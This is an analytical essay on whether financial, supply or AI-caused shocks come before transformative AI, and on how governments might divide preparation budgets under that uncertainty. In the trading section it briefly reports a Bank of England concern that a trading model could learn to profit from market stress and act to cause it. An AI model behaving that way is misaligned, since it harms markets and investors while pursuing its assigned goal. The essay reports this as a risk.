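These are estimates for normal conditions. After a war, many companies would want the same factory equipment at once, and some of the engineers who know how to use it might be in Taiwan.

If training compute in the earlier example grew for one more year, stayed level for four and then resumed fivefold growth, transformative AI would arrive after 6.9 years instead of 2.9. That four-year delay is longer than a financial crisis would cause, and central banks could not shorten it. Better algorithms would still improve AI, and companies could move chips from serving customers to research. The largest developers could outbid everyone else for the remaining chips, so the best models might keep improving while most people had less access to AI.

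Unlike a crash, a chip shortage would make used chips more valuable, which would protect loans secured on them. But companies waiting for new chips might be unable to repay their loans for buildings that are still empty.

Power shortages are more local, and companies can sometimes work around them. *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays* (Jolyen, 2026) describes a data centre in New Jersey whose operator turned off temporary generators before its permanent supply was ready. Nebius, which had promised the capacity to Microsoft, now expects to deliver nearly half of it in the second quarter of 2027 instead of 2026. The delay is only a few months, but Microsoft may be able to cancel if it lasts too long.

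Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow data-centre construction and reduce Gulf countries' investment in AI.

Political limits on construction can have the same effect as a power shortage. After the American midterm elections, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If the whole world lost 30% of that year's new computing power, total capacity would grow by a factor of 2.05 instead of 2.5, a loss of less than three months' growth. Such losses would have to continue for several years to delay AI as much as a long interruption in chip supply.

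## When AI itself causes the shock

A shock can delay AI, but AI can also cause a shock long before it is transformative. Suppose that by 2029 AI does a fifth of all office work, many former office workers stop paying their mortgages, and banks fail in 2030. The crisis would come before AI could do nearly all white-collar work, but it would happen only because AI had already changed the economy, so neither "the crisis came first" nor "AI came first" would describe it well.

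AI could cause a shock through the debts behind the data-centre boom. It could also cut wages faster than the economy can adjust, make cyberattacks and rushed software repairs more common, or lead investors' trading systems to sell all at once.

### Lost wages and weak demand

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models how AI could cause a slump by working well:

1. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper.
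2. When many firms do this, workers as a group earn less and spend less.
3. Firms sell less than they expected, which squeezes their profits.
4. To cut costs, they replace more staff.

New kinds of work for people can stop the spiral. The model follows labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

change in labour's share = new tasks for people − work that AI takes over − *β* × sales shortfall

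The shortfall is the percentage by which sales fall below what firms expected. *β* measures how strongly firms respond by automating more, and Chen sets it at 0.3.

Spending falls in the model when income shifts from workers, who spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn, to owners of capital, who spend 15 cents. Labour's share of income starts at 56%, so household spending is 0.85 × 56% + 0.15 × 44%, or about 54% of output. If labour's share fell to 40%, spending would be 43% of output, a drop of about a fifth. Chen acknowledges that studies put owners' spending higher, at 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, the same fall in labour's share would reduce spending by about an eighth.

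The model also assumes that firms adopt AI very quickly. In it, AI can eventually do about 60% of tasks, and firms automate at most 80% of those, or roughly half of all tasks. With Chen's settings, adoption rises from 10% to 90% of that maximum in about 2.2 years.

Chen simulates three rates of AI progress over ten years, with no government response:

| AI capability grows by | What happens in the model |
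|---|---|
| 5% a year | Labour's share declines slowly, much as it has since 1960 |
| 20% a year | Household spending falls by 5% to 12% |
| 40% a year | Household spending falls by 15% to 30% |

For comparison, American household spending fell 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. In the 20% case, labour's share falls by 20% to 40%, which would take it from 56% to between 45% and 34%. Chen also writes that without government action the share in this case collapses towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 20% to 40%. It is also unclear which case is closest to reality, because AI tests do not measure capability on the model's scale.

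Chen gives a formula for the speed of AI progress above which the spiral feeds on itself. If AI creates no new tasks for people, the threshold is:

(1 − *βc*) / (*βc*) × *f*

where *c* is the 85% of wages that workers spend, and *f*, set at 0.15, measures how readily firms swap workers for AI. These values give about 44% a year, and new tasks would raise the threshold further. By this formula, even the 40% case would not be explosive, although Chen says it is. The simulations and the formula therefore disagree about where the danger begins.

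In the 20% case of Chen's model, transfers to workers worth 10% of output keep labour's share above 40% if they begin within six months, and the slump deepens roughly in proportion to the delay. For the United States, 10% of output is about $3 trillion a year. Congress approved about $2 trillion of relief within weeks when the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, but that emergency was obvious. In Chen's model, output, productivity and profits can keep rising while wages fall, so a government could easily take longer than six months to notice the slump.

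Chen calls the work "a stress test, not a forecast". In 2,000 runs with randomly chosen inputs, the typical result was harmless because new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the input ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

The spiral could weaken if firms learn to expect lower sales, because they keep automating in response to poor sales only while sales are worse than they expected. Competition may also weaken it by forcing firms to pass on their savings as lower prices, so that people can buy as much with smaller wages. Lower prices would not help with a mortgage, though, because the monthly payment stays the same.

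### From lost wages to a banking crisis

Lenders assume that well-paid professionals will keep their incomes. In Chen's example, a borrower earns 50% more than their debt payments and has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. A permanent 20% pay cut raises the chance to 18%, and a 30% cut raises it to 40%.

Many such defaults would threaten the banking system only if the lost income does not return, many borrowers in the same places or occupations lose it together, and they cannot renegotiate their loans. Chen points out that local collapses often stay local. House prices fell by 40% in Detroit as its car industry shrank in the 2000s, and by 30% in Houston during the 1980s energy bust, though the Houston collapse also contributed to widespread failures among savings and loan institutions. AI would do more damage if it cut office workers' incomes in many cities in the same year.

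In February 2026, a month before Chen's paper, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a similar story. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* describes an imagined June 2028, after a year in which AI has pushed American unemployment above 10% and the S&P 500 has lost more than a third of its value. Shares in several software, payment and delivery companies fell on the next trading day, although investors were also worried about tariffs. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that employers were advertising more software engineering jobs than a year earlier, and that firms would adopt AI more gradually than in the story. Other critics argued that the money firms save on wages stays in the economy, because their owners can spend or invest it.

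Employment data do not show a spiral so far. Chen compared 22 groups of American occupations between 2019 and 2023 and found no significant link between exposure to AI and employment. Wages grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, but they had also done so from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The extra slowdown after 2019 was small enough to be due to chance. These figures end before companies began to use AI agents widely, so they are weak evidence about 2026. In early November 2026, fewer Americans were applying for unemployment benefits.

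Those applications could fail to show the start of a spiral. Chen expects firms to stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and a graduate who never gets a first job does not appear in the layoff figures. A more specific warning would be missed mortgage payments by people with excellent credit in technology centres such as San Francisco and Seattle.

### Cyberattacks and failed updates

The Bank of England found in July that progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could strengthen attackers and leave many banks dependent on the same few technology suppliers. Fed Governor Barr warned in April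 2025 that criminals were using AI to defraud banks by imitating people's voices and faces.

A technical failure at one bank can spread to others through payments. Suppose a large bank's systems stop at noon, when it still has to send other banks $100 billion that day. Those banks were counting on the money, so they delay their own payments. No bank has made a loss yet, and the central bank can lend to those that run short. If engineers restore the systems by evening, the failure does very little harm. If it lasts for days, or if attackers have damaged the records of who owns what, customers may rush to withdraw money from banks that were sound the day before.

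Shared technology makes it more likely that several banks fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that if institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may no longer be isolated. The article is conceptual and does not estimate how often this would happen.

AI can also cause failures by helping defenders. It finds old software flaws much faster than people did, so companies hurry to install repairs, known as patches, before attackers can exploit the flaws. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) quotes a security executive who says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. According to the security firm Qualys, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

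Suppose each repair has a one-in-2,000 chance, an invented figure, of causing a serious outage at a company that installs it. A company that installs 170 repairs in a month would then have about an 8% chance of a serious outage that month, compared with about 50% if it installs 1,400. The real increase is probably smaller, because software makers bundle many repairs into one update that customers can test as a whole.

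Companies could lower this risk by rushing fewer patches. CNA reports that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws that researchers had disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. But it is hard to know in advance which ones they will use. The FBI has warned that since at least August, criminals and state-backed hackers have been using AI to automate intrusions in finance, energy and other sectors.

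The danger may be greatest over the next few years, while companies fix old flaws in their software. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. If she is right, the risk should eventually fall, although new software will bring new flaws.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed between 12 and 17 November. The organisations and officials gave the explanations below, as reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?* and the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

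| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft email | A problem from an earlier network upgrade, "not related to cyber or AI / agents" |
| 13 November | Air traffic control communications | A new router destabilised the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

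Customers of Wells Fargo and Bank of America also reported problems on 16 November, and United Airlines had a separate outage that grounded flights. None of these events comes close to a loss of essential supply or a financial crisis.

The causes of the aviation failure are the best documented. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, its longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, explained the failure to Congress on 1 December. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician working for the contractor L3Harris had failed to install a router in Arkansas on 21 October and tried again on 13 November. He did not know that the fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. When he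 forced the installation through, the router flooded a backup copper line with signals. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that the flood spread until radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres.

AI plays no part in that account, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's AI tool was not involved. The companies still disagree about the equipment. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise says the newly installed device, which it made, worked exactly as configured. The FAA's findings are preliminary, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

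The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA had been repairing a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that researchers found this flaw with heavy help from AI, and that no other recent outage had a public, explicit link to AI. But The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a report that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. Even if AI found it, the maintenance to fix it caused the outage.

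The cause of the bank outages is disputed. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed only a software bug. According to three unnamed people who spoke to the *Washington Sun*, bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed the banks' systems. Stanciuc (2026) repeats this report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but notes that The Next Web had not verified it. Both explanations could be true, since a patch can introduce or expose a bug.

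Officials have firmly denied an attack. Clayton testified on 18 November that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. CBS News' *“No indication” recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* reports that an FBI deputy director saw no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries were not responsible, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. Officials made these statements within a week of the first failure, before investigators had finished.

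Some headlines went far beyond the evidence. A Fortune headline on 17 November described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI", although no official had said that an AI system acted on its own. The next day, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the more plausible concern, the growing number of flaws and patches.

Experts who suspect a common cause argue that so many failures in one week are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The chance of such a cluster depends on how many outages would have been counted. If outages prominent enough to count happen at random once every two weeks on average, the chance that at least one week in a year has six or more is below 0.1%. If they happen three times every two weeks, the chance is about 21%. After the aviation failure, journalists and the public probably noticed outages that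 would normally have received little attention.

The best available count supports that view. Rob Karas, an official at the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, compared the week with the previous 52 and found only slightly more outages than usual, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). But his count covered outages across the internet, so two or three of the largest could still have shared a cause.

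### Trading systems that react alike

If many investors use similar AI models, the models may respond to the same news by selling the same shares. These sales push prices down, which may trigger the models to sell more.

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 5%, and each 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by another 0.3%. The later falls are 1.5%, 0.45% and so on, and the total is 5 / (1 − 0.3), or about 7.1%. If more investors reacted the same way and the 0.3% rose to 0.6%, the total would be 5 / (1 − 0.6), or 12.5%. If it reached 1% or more, prices would keep falling until other investors started buying.

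This kind of loop is older than modern AI. In October 1987, many large American investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell, and the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in a day. In May 2010, automated trading helped push American shares down about 9% and most of the way back up within an hour. Neither crash caused a recession or a banking crisis.

AI could make such loops stronger because a few companies supply the most capable models. The Financial Stability Board warned of this risk in 2024. But investors can give the same model different data and instructions, and some will want to buy when others sell. In April 2025, the Bank of England raised a separate possibility, that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it.

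American exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. A halt gives people time to correct a computer error, but it helps less if the trading models all predict that a company will struggle to repay its debts. Trading systems are therefore more likely to worsen a crisis than to start one, mainly by forcing losses on funds that have borrowed to buy shares.

### Recording a shock that AI caused

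A forecasting question about the order should give an AI-caused shock its own answer. Four answers cover the possibilities:

- a shock that AI did not cause comes first;
- a shock that AI caused comes first;
- the AI milestone comes first;
- none of these happens before the deadline.

The second answer needs a test, such as whether the shock would still have happened within a year of the same date if AI companies had built and sold nothing since 2022. The record should also show how AI caused the shock (through debt, lost wages, technical failure or trading) and which AI milestones had already been reached. In the example of a crisis in 2030, it would show that lost wages caused the crisis and that AI was doing a fifth of office work but could not yet do nearly all of it. Readers who define transformative AI differently could then work out for themselves which came first.

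The November outages were too small to count, but whoever judges the question can use them for practice. The judge would classify the aviation failure as not caused by AI. For the NSA outage, the judge would need to know who found the flaw and whether the agency would otherwise have done the same work that week. Since the FAA took nearly three weeks to reach even a preliminary finding, a judge should have about a year to decide. If the cause is still disputed then, the judge can split the result, for example 60% to an AI-caused shock and 40% to another kind.

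Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same risk twice. The working rates so far, 5% a year for a financial crisis and 1.5% for a loss of essential supply, already include crises that start with AI companies' debts. But these rates are based mostly on events from before AI could displace office workers or find software flaws, so forecasters need to add those risks.

Suppose AI debts account for 1.5 points of the crisis rate, and lost wages, technical failures and trading together add 0.75 points. Both figures are guesses. AI-caused shocks then have a rate of 2.25% a year, and other shocks 5%. With the AI milestone at 11.7% a year, which matches a median of October 2032, the chances of coming first are:

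| Outcome | Yearly rate | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Shock that AI did not cause | 5% | 26% |
| Shock that AI caused | 2.25% | 12% |
| AI milestone | 11.7% | 62% |

These chances don't account for the deadline and are based on constant, independent rates. In practice, the rates for lost wages and technical failures should rise as AI becomes more capable, while the rate for AI debts should fall as companies repay them.

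## Choosing priorities when the order is uncertain

If the AI milestone has a median date of October 2032, a shock still has nearly a two-in-five chance of coming first. A government that prepared only for AI or only for a crash would be taking a large risk. Knowing which order is more likely isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget, because a measure may do little good under that order and a great deal under the other.

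### A method for dividing money and effort

A ministry, a foundation or a research group can work through the choice in six steps:

1. List the possible measures, including those it already pays for.
2. Score each measure twice on the same scale, once for a world where the shock comes first and once for a world where AI does. The score is the difference the measure would make compared with doing without it.
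3. Estimate each measure's cost and its lead time, which is the time between deciding on it and having it work.
4. Estimate how much warning people will have of the event.
5. Sort the measures into those to do now, those to prepare with a trigger (an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a prepared response) and those to postpone.
6. Divide the money, and set a date to repeat the exercise.

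The scores are judgements, so several people should score the measures separately and write down their reasons before choosing a number.

### An example with three measures

Suppose a government can afford one of three measures that cost the same. Measure A gives the central bank new tools for lending in a crisis. Measure B pays for a team that responds to AI incidents. Measure C is income support that expands automatically when unemployment rises. The scores are invented.

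| Measure | Shock first | AI first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crisis lending tools | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B: response to AI incidents | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| C: automatic income support | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the shock comes first, the expected values are:

- A: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- B: 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 6*p*
- C: 7

B has the highest expected value when *p* is below 50%, C when it is between 50% and 62.5%, and A when it is above 62.5%. At 30%, for example, B is worth 8.2, C 7 and A 4.4.

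Regret is the difference in score between the chosen measure and the best one available, given the order that actually occurs. If AI came first, a government that had chosen A would have a regret of 8 points, because B would have scored 8 points higher. The regret from choosing C is never more than 3 points, so a government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should choose C.

To use expected value, the government needs a probability it is willing to act on. The method also assumes that a score of 10 is exactly twice as good as a score of 5, and that the government will accept a bad result in one case in exchange for a better average.

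The regret rule needs no probabilities, so it gives an order with a 1% chance the same weight as one with a 99% chance. Its result also depends on which measures are listed. Suppose an official adds measure D, worth 16 if the shock comes first and nothing if AI does. The largest regrets become 8 for A, 12 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. A replaces C as the best choice, although the scores of A and C have not changed.

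A more cautious government could compare only the worst scores, which are 2 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C. It would choose C even if B scored 1,000 when AI came first.

People who distrust a single probability may still agree on a range. At a crisis rate of 5% a year, the chance that a financial crisis comes before transformative AI is between 7% and 63%, depending on the AI forecast. Within that range, the expected value of B is at most 0.8 points below that of the best option, while C can be 2.6 points below, so B is the safer choice. If the government also doubts the crisis rate and widens the range to 4–85%, B can fall short by up to 3.9 points and C by only 2.8, so C is safer again.

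In Wiblin's (2026) interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, an Oxford researcher, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among 14 common mistakes. He mainly means regret as a feeling. People avoid long projects, even when those are the best bet, because they would feel foolish if AI arrived before they finished. In the table, regret means lost benefit, so his objection does not rule out minimising it when nobody trusts the probabilities.

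Most governments can also split their money. Suppose each measure has diminishing returns, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of its full benefit, and the benefits add up. The best shares are then proportional to the square of each measure's expected value:

| Chance the shock comes first | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 62% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| 63% | 36% | 28% | 36% |

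C gets about a third of the money throughout. The argument about the order affects only how the rest is split between A and B.

### What to do now, prepare or postpone

Scores alone do not show when to act. That depends on whether a measure takes longer to build than the warning will last.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Do now | The measure helps under either order, or takes longer to build than the warning will last |
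| Prepare with a trigger | It helps mainly under one order, and people can finish the remaining steps after the warning |
| Postpone | It helps mainly under one order, and waiting costs little or would show how to do it better |

Ord gives the example of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town should prepare for both possibilities instead of assuming the more convenient date. It needs an evacuation plan immediately, because it may not have time for anything else. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which will help only if the eruption comes later.

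Many measures take a long time to set up but cost little until they are used, and once set up they can be used quickly. Income support can take years to prepare because legislators have to pass a law and officials have to build a payment system, but most of the cost comes when people receive the money. The government should therefore build the system now and have payments start automatically when unemployment rises. Crisis lending is similar, since a central bank can lend within days once it has the authority and the procedures. An incident team needs trained people before the first incident, though it can start small. Detailed retraining courses for workers displaced by AI can probably wait, because nobody yet knows which jobs will be left.

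Measures should also score lower the longer they take to put in place. At the constant rates used earlier, a measure that takes three years has an 86% chance of being ready before a financial crisis. Its chance of being ready before transformative AI is 70% if the median arrival date is October 2032, but only 15% if the median is the end of 2027. Anyone who expects transformative AI that soon should favour measures that can work within months.

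### Matching triggers to evidence

In their April review of forecasts of general AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies:

| Policy | What should start it |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | Evidence that an AI system has a dangerous capability |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | No trigger, because support should be continuous |
| Help for displaced workers | Observed job losses, lower wages or changes in productivity |

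They would plan for security as if AI will arrive early. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need to test models before companies release them. Research programmes take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them whenever forecasts change wastes money. The government can wait for evidence of harm before helping workers, but only if it has already built the means to deliver that help. Sarma and colleagues warn that very rapid automation could overwhelm retraining and other gradual remedies.

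They also suggest when to reconsider a whole plan. If AI can complete software projects that last several weeks, or if companies have automated more than half of AI research, planners should question any assumption that transformative AI is far away.

However, they warn against using such milestones to trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and achieved top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these results. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI crosses them.

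This objection is much stronger for some triggers than for others. An automatic trigger suits income support, because a statistics office publishes unemployment figures regularly and a government can stop extra payments when people find work. It is harder to tell whether companies have automated half of AI research, because the data are private and the answer depends on what counts as research. That trigger should start a review, with a deadline for officials to either act or explain publicly why they have not.

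### Ranking preparations without probabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking the capabilities governments should have without first deciding which crisis is most likely. It argues that the usual approach of ranking risks by likelihood and impact prepares governments for the wrong details. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

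Their method starts with a set of AI crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. This makes the scenarios varied and any bias easier to see. Of the 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners drew up in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the planners derived from them.

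For each capability and scenario, raters answer three questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A decision rule combines these answers. Under the "no-regret" rule, for instance, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. The capability's rank depends on the share of scenarios in which it counts.

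Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the five rules tested. A government could therefore begin with coordination before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

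Mengesha and colleagues also judged that, of the 13 capabilities they rated, governments would need to prepare 12 in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail.

These results are only illustrative. The research team did the ratings itself, covered 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. Counting scenarios equally also favours capabilities that help a little in many crises over those that help a lot in a few. The ranking does not show how much to spend on each capability or when to activate it. Because all four classes are AI crises, it also cannot show whether an incident team is worth more than crisis lending tools.

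Some of its advice is easy enough to follow anyway. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking existing contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite Chatham House research that found governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic rather than beforehand. A government could add a banking crisis and a loss of chip supplies to the scenarios and use the same method to compare preparations for both orders.

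### Risks of waiting and risks of a transition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from remaining in a situation, so it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

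Bostrom was concerned with threats to humanity's survival, but the distinction also applies to smaller disasters. Financial crises and a war over Taiwan are state risks, while losing control of transformative AI is mainly a step risk.

The value of reducing a state risk therefore depends heavily on when AI arrives. Suppose a reform lowers the rate of financial crises from 5% to 4% a year. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, the reform reduces the chance of a crisis before then by about one percentage point. If AI arrives in mid-2050, the reform reduces that chance by about eight points, from 69% to 61%. A measure that makes the transition to AI safer has about the same value whichever date AI arrives, as long as it is ready in time.

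The distinction also helps in judging a delay. If a crash postponed transformative AI by two and a half years, the working rate of 6.5% a year implies about a 15% chance of another financial crisis or loss of essential supply in that time. The delay would make the transition safer only if people used it to prepare. AI also poses state risks before it is transformative, since criminals can use existing systems for cyberattacks each year.

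### When early work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that one main reason to do work late is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. They may spend years on the wrong problem or on a solution that later tools would make easy. He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early.

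He also gave reasons to start some work early:

- A change of direction helps more if people make it before they have gone far the wrong way.
- Skills and better organisation keep paying off for years.
- Money and supporters can attract more of both.
- Some research has many stages that people must complete one after another.

He concluded that people should first build general resources, such as money, influence and trained staff, and do more of the specific work later. These resources are useful when the order is uncertain because people can use them for a banking crisis or for AI. Savings in technology shares are an exception, because they would lose value in a crash.

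At the time of Ord's earlier work, experts in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which left about 25 years to prepare. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. That leaves less time to build up resources, and almost none if the 2027 forecasts are right. He wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it.

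Ord still defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance that transformative AI arrives in that time at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as good as an instant alternative to match it. If the chance that AI comes first were 50%, the book would need to be twice as good. Ord guesses that a person's best five- to ten-year project would remain their best option about half the time.

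On the online forum LessWrong, one reply to *Broad Timelines* accepts the wide range of dates but argues that most people should still focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. The commenter expects this work to do little harm if AI arrives late. Another reader disagrees, pointing out that AI companies justify building faster by claiming that AI is coming soon anyway. The risk of harm is therefore greatest for people who respond to the prospect of early AI by building it themselves, and much smaller for those who test it or plan for emergencies.

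The order of events also affects which slow projects are worthwhile. If a shock comes first and delays AI, a treaty or a new research field has more time to mature. But the world may also have changed by then. Ord imagines that by 2035 a burst bubble could have eliminated today's leading AI companies, or China could have invaded Taiwan. Methods for testing any company's models would still be useful after such changes, while plans that depend on particular companies or politicians would lose much of their value.

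### The case for preparing for a shock first

Planners have far more evidence about financial and infrastructure shocks than about transformative AI. Historians have recorded dozens of financial crises, and engineers have investigated many blackouts, so planners can learn which preparations worked. A bank can also rehearse a payment failure this year and correct what goes wrong, whereas nobody can be sure that a plan for transformative AI works until such AI exists.

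The best argument for preparing for a shock is that it preserves the money and expert staff that governments will need for AI. If the scores for crisis lending leave out this benefit, they are too low.

Frequent shocks do not necessarily deserve more new money. Central banks and grid operators already have large staffs and long experience, so another million dollars may change little. A small AI safety group can't do much to prevent a banking crisis, but it can protect itself by keeping enough cash to keep operating through one.

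### The case for preparing for AI first

Supporters of prioritizing AI begin with the stakes. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that a 1% chance of human extinction is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. If higher stakes raised every score in the example's AI-first column tenfold, B would be the best choice unless the chance of a shock coming first was above 91%, so the order would hardly affect the decision.

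But the scores reflect how much a measure would help, which may be little even when the event is huge. If the incident team could do only a tenth as much about the larger danger, its score would return to 10. High stakes therefore most strongly favor measures that plausibly reduce the danger, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

Another reason to begin now is that international agreements and expert institutions take years to build, so a government can't create them at short notice. There may also be little time left, and if transformative AI arrives in 2027, slow measures will come too late. Sarma and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise starting immediately with actions that people can finish quickly.

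They also give reasons for restraint. Early, poorly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Almost any amount of spending also looks justified when planners compare it with a possible catastrophe.

The case for prioritizing AI work is strongest where the work is neglected and can start quickly, as with model testing and incident response. Preparing for financial and infrastructure shocks deserves priority where a failure would leave governments or research groups unable to act on AI. Most of the disagreement is about how to spend the money left after funding these two kinds of work.

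### When "robust" becomes an excuse

A robust measure is a policy that does acceptably well whichever event comes first. Unless someone defines "acceptably", officials can call almost any programme robust, give each one a little money and avoid choosing between them.

With the diminishing returns assumed earlier and a 30% chance of a shock first, dividing the budget equally among A, B and C works almost as well as the best division, producing a total benefit of 11.3 compared with 11.6. But suppose a measure achieves nothing unless it gets at least 40% of the budget, perhaps because a payment system that is only one-third built cannot pay anyone. An equal division would then produce no benefit, while dropping A and splitting the money between B and C would still produce 10.7.

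Officials can guard against this by setting a minimum score before they see the results. If a robust measure had to score at least 6 under both orders, only C would qualify. Officials should also state the smallest budget at which each measure works and name the programmes that will lose money to pay for it.

Not every organisation has to prepare for both orders. Ord recommends that people specialise in different arrival dates for transformative AI so that together they cover the plausible range. Similarly, a central bank could concentrate on crisis lending while an AI institute trains an incident team. A body such as a cabinet office or a large foundation would then have to compare their plans, since each organisation may assume that another is covering what it has left out.

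## What to prepare in case the shock comes first

An organisation preparing for an early shock has to guess how people will react. After a crash in AI shares, voters might lose interest in AI, or they might demand that governments rein in AI companies. The published plans differ mainly because they rest on different guesses.

### Keep quiet, save money or organise

Leicht advises experts who lose credibility in a crash to "do nothing" and return when interest revives. He thinks adding careful caveats now would not help, because sceptics would quote them as admissions. After a crash, experts could truthfully say they had predicted technical progress, not share prices. But policymakers keep memos and meeting notes, and the excuse would remind them of everything else the experts had said.

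The advice works only if interest revives before governments make their important decisions. In 2008, Congress passed its main rescue law 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, and experts who kept quiet until then would have had no influence on its terms. Silence also suits individuals with a record of bold forecasts better than it suits a government testing institute, which cannot avoid public attention. Leicht himself thinks the backlash may never come, because investors who sell some AI assets may simply buy others.

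In his 2024 essay, Todd expected that in a crash, safety groups would lose money and influence at the same time, because many of their donors hold AI shares and AI policy would seem less urgent. He advised the groups to plan for a funding cut, avoid exaggerating what AI will soon do, and say publicly that a crash is possible. Leicht, writing later, thought it was already too late to hedge publicly.

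A group can estimate the reserve it needs. Suppose it spends $4 million a year and gets $2.8 million of that from donors with large AI holdings. If those donors' wealth halves and they keep giving the same share of it, the group loses $1.4 million a year. To get through two such years without cuts, it needs a reserve of $2.8 million, or a little over eight months' spending.

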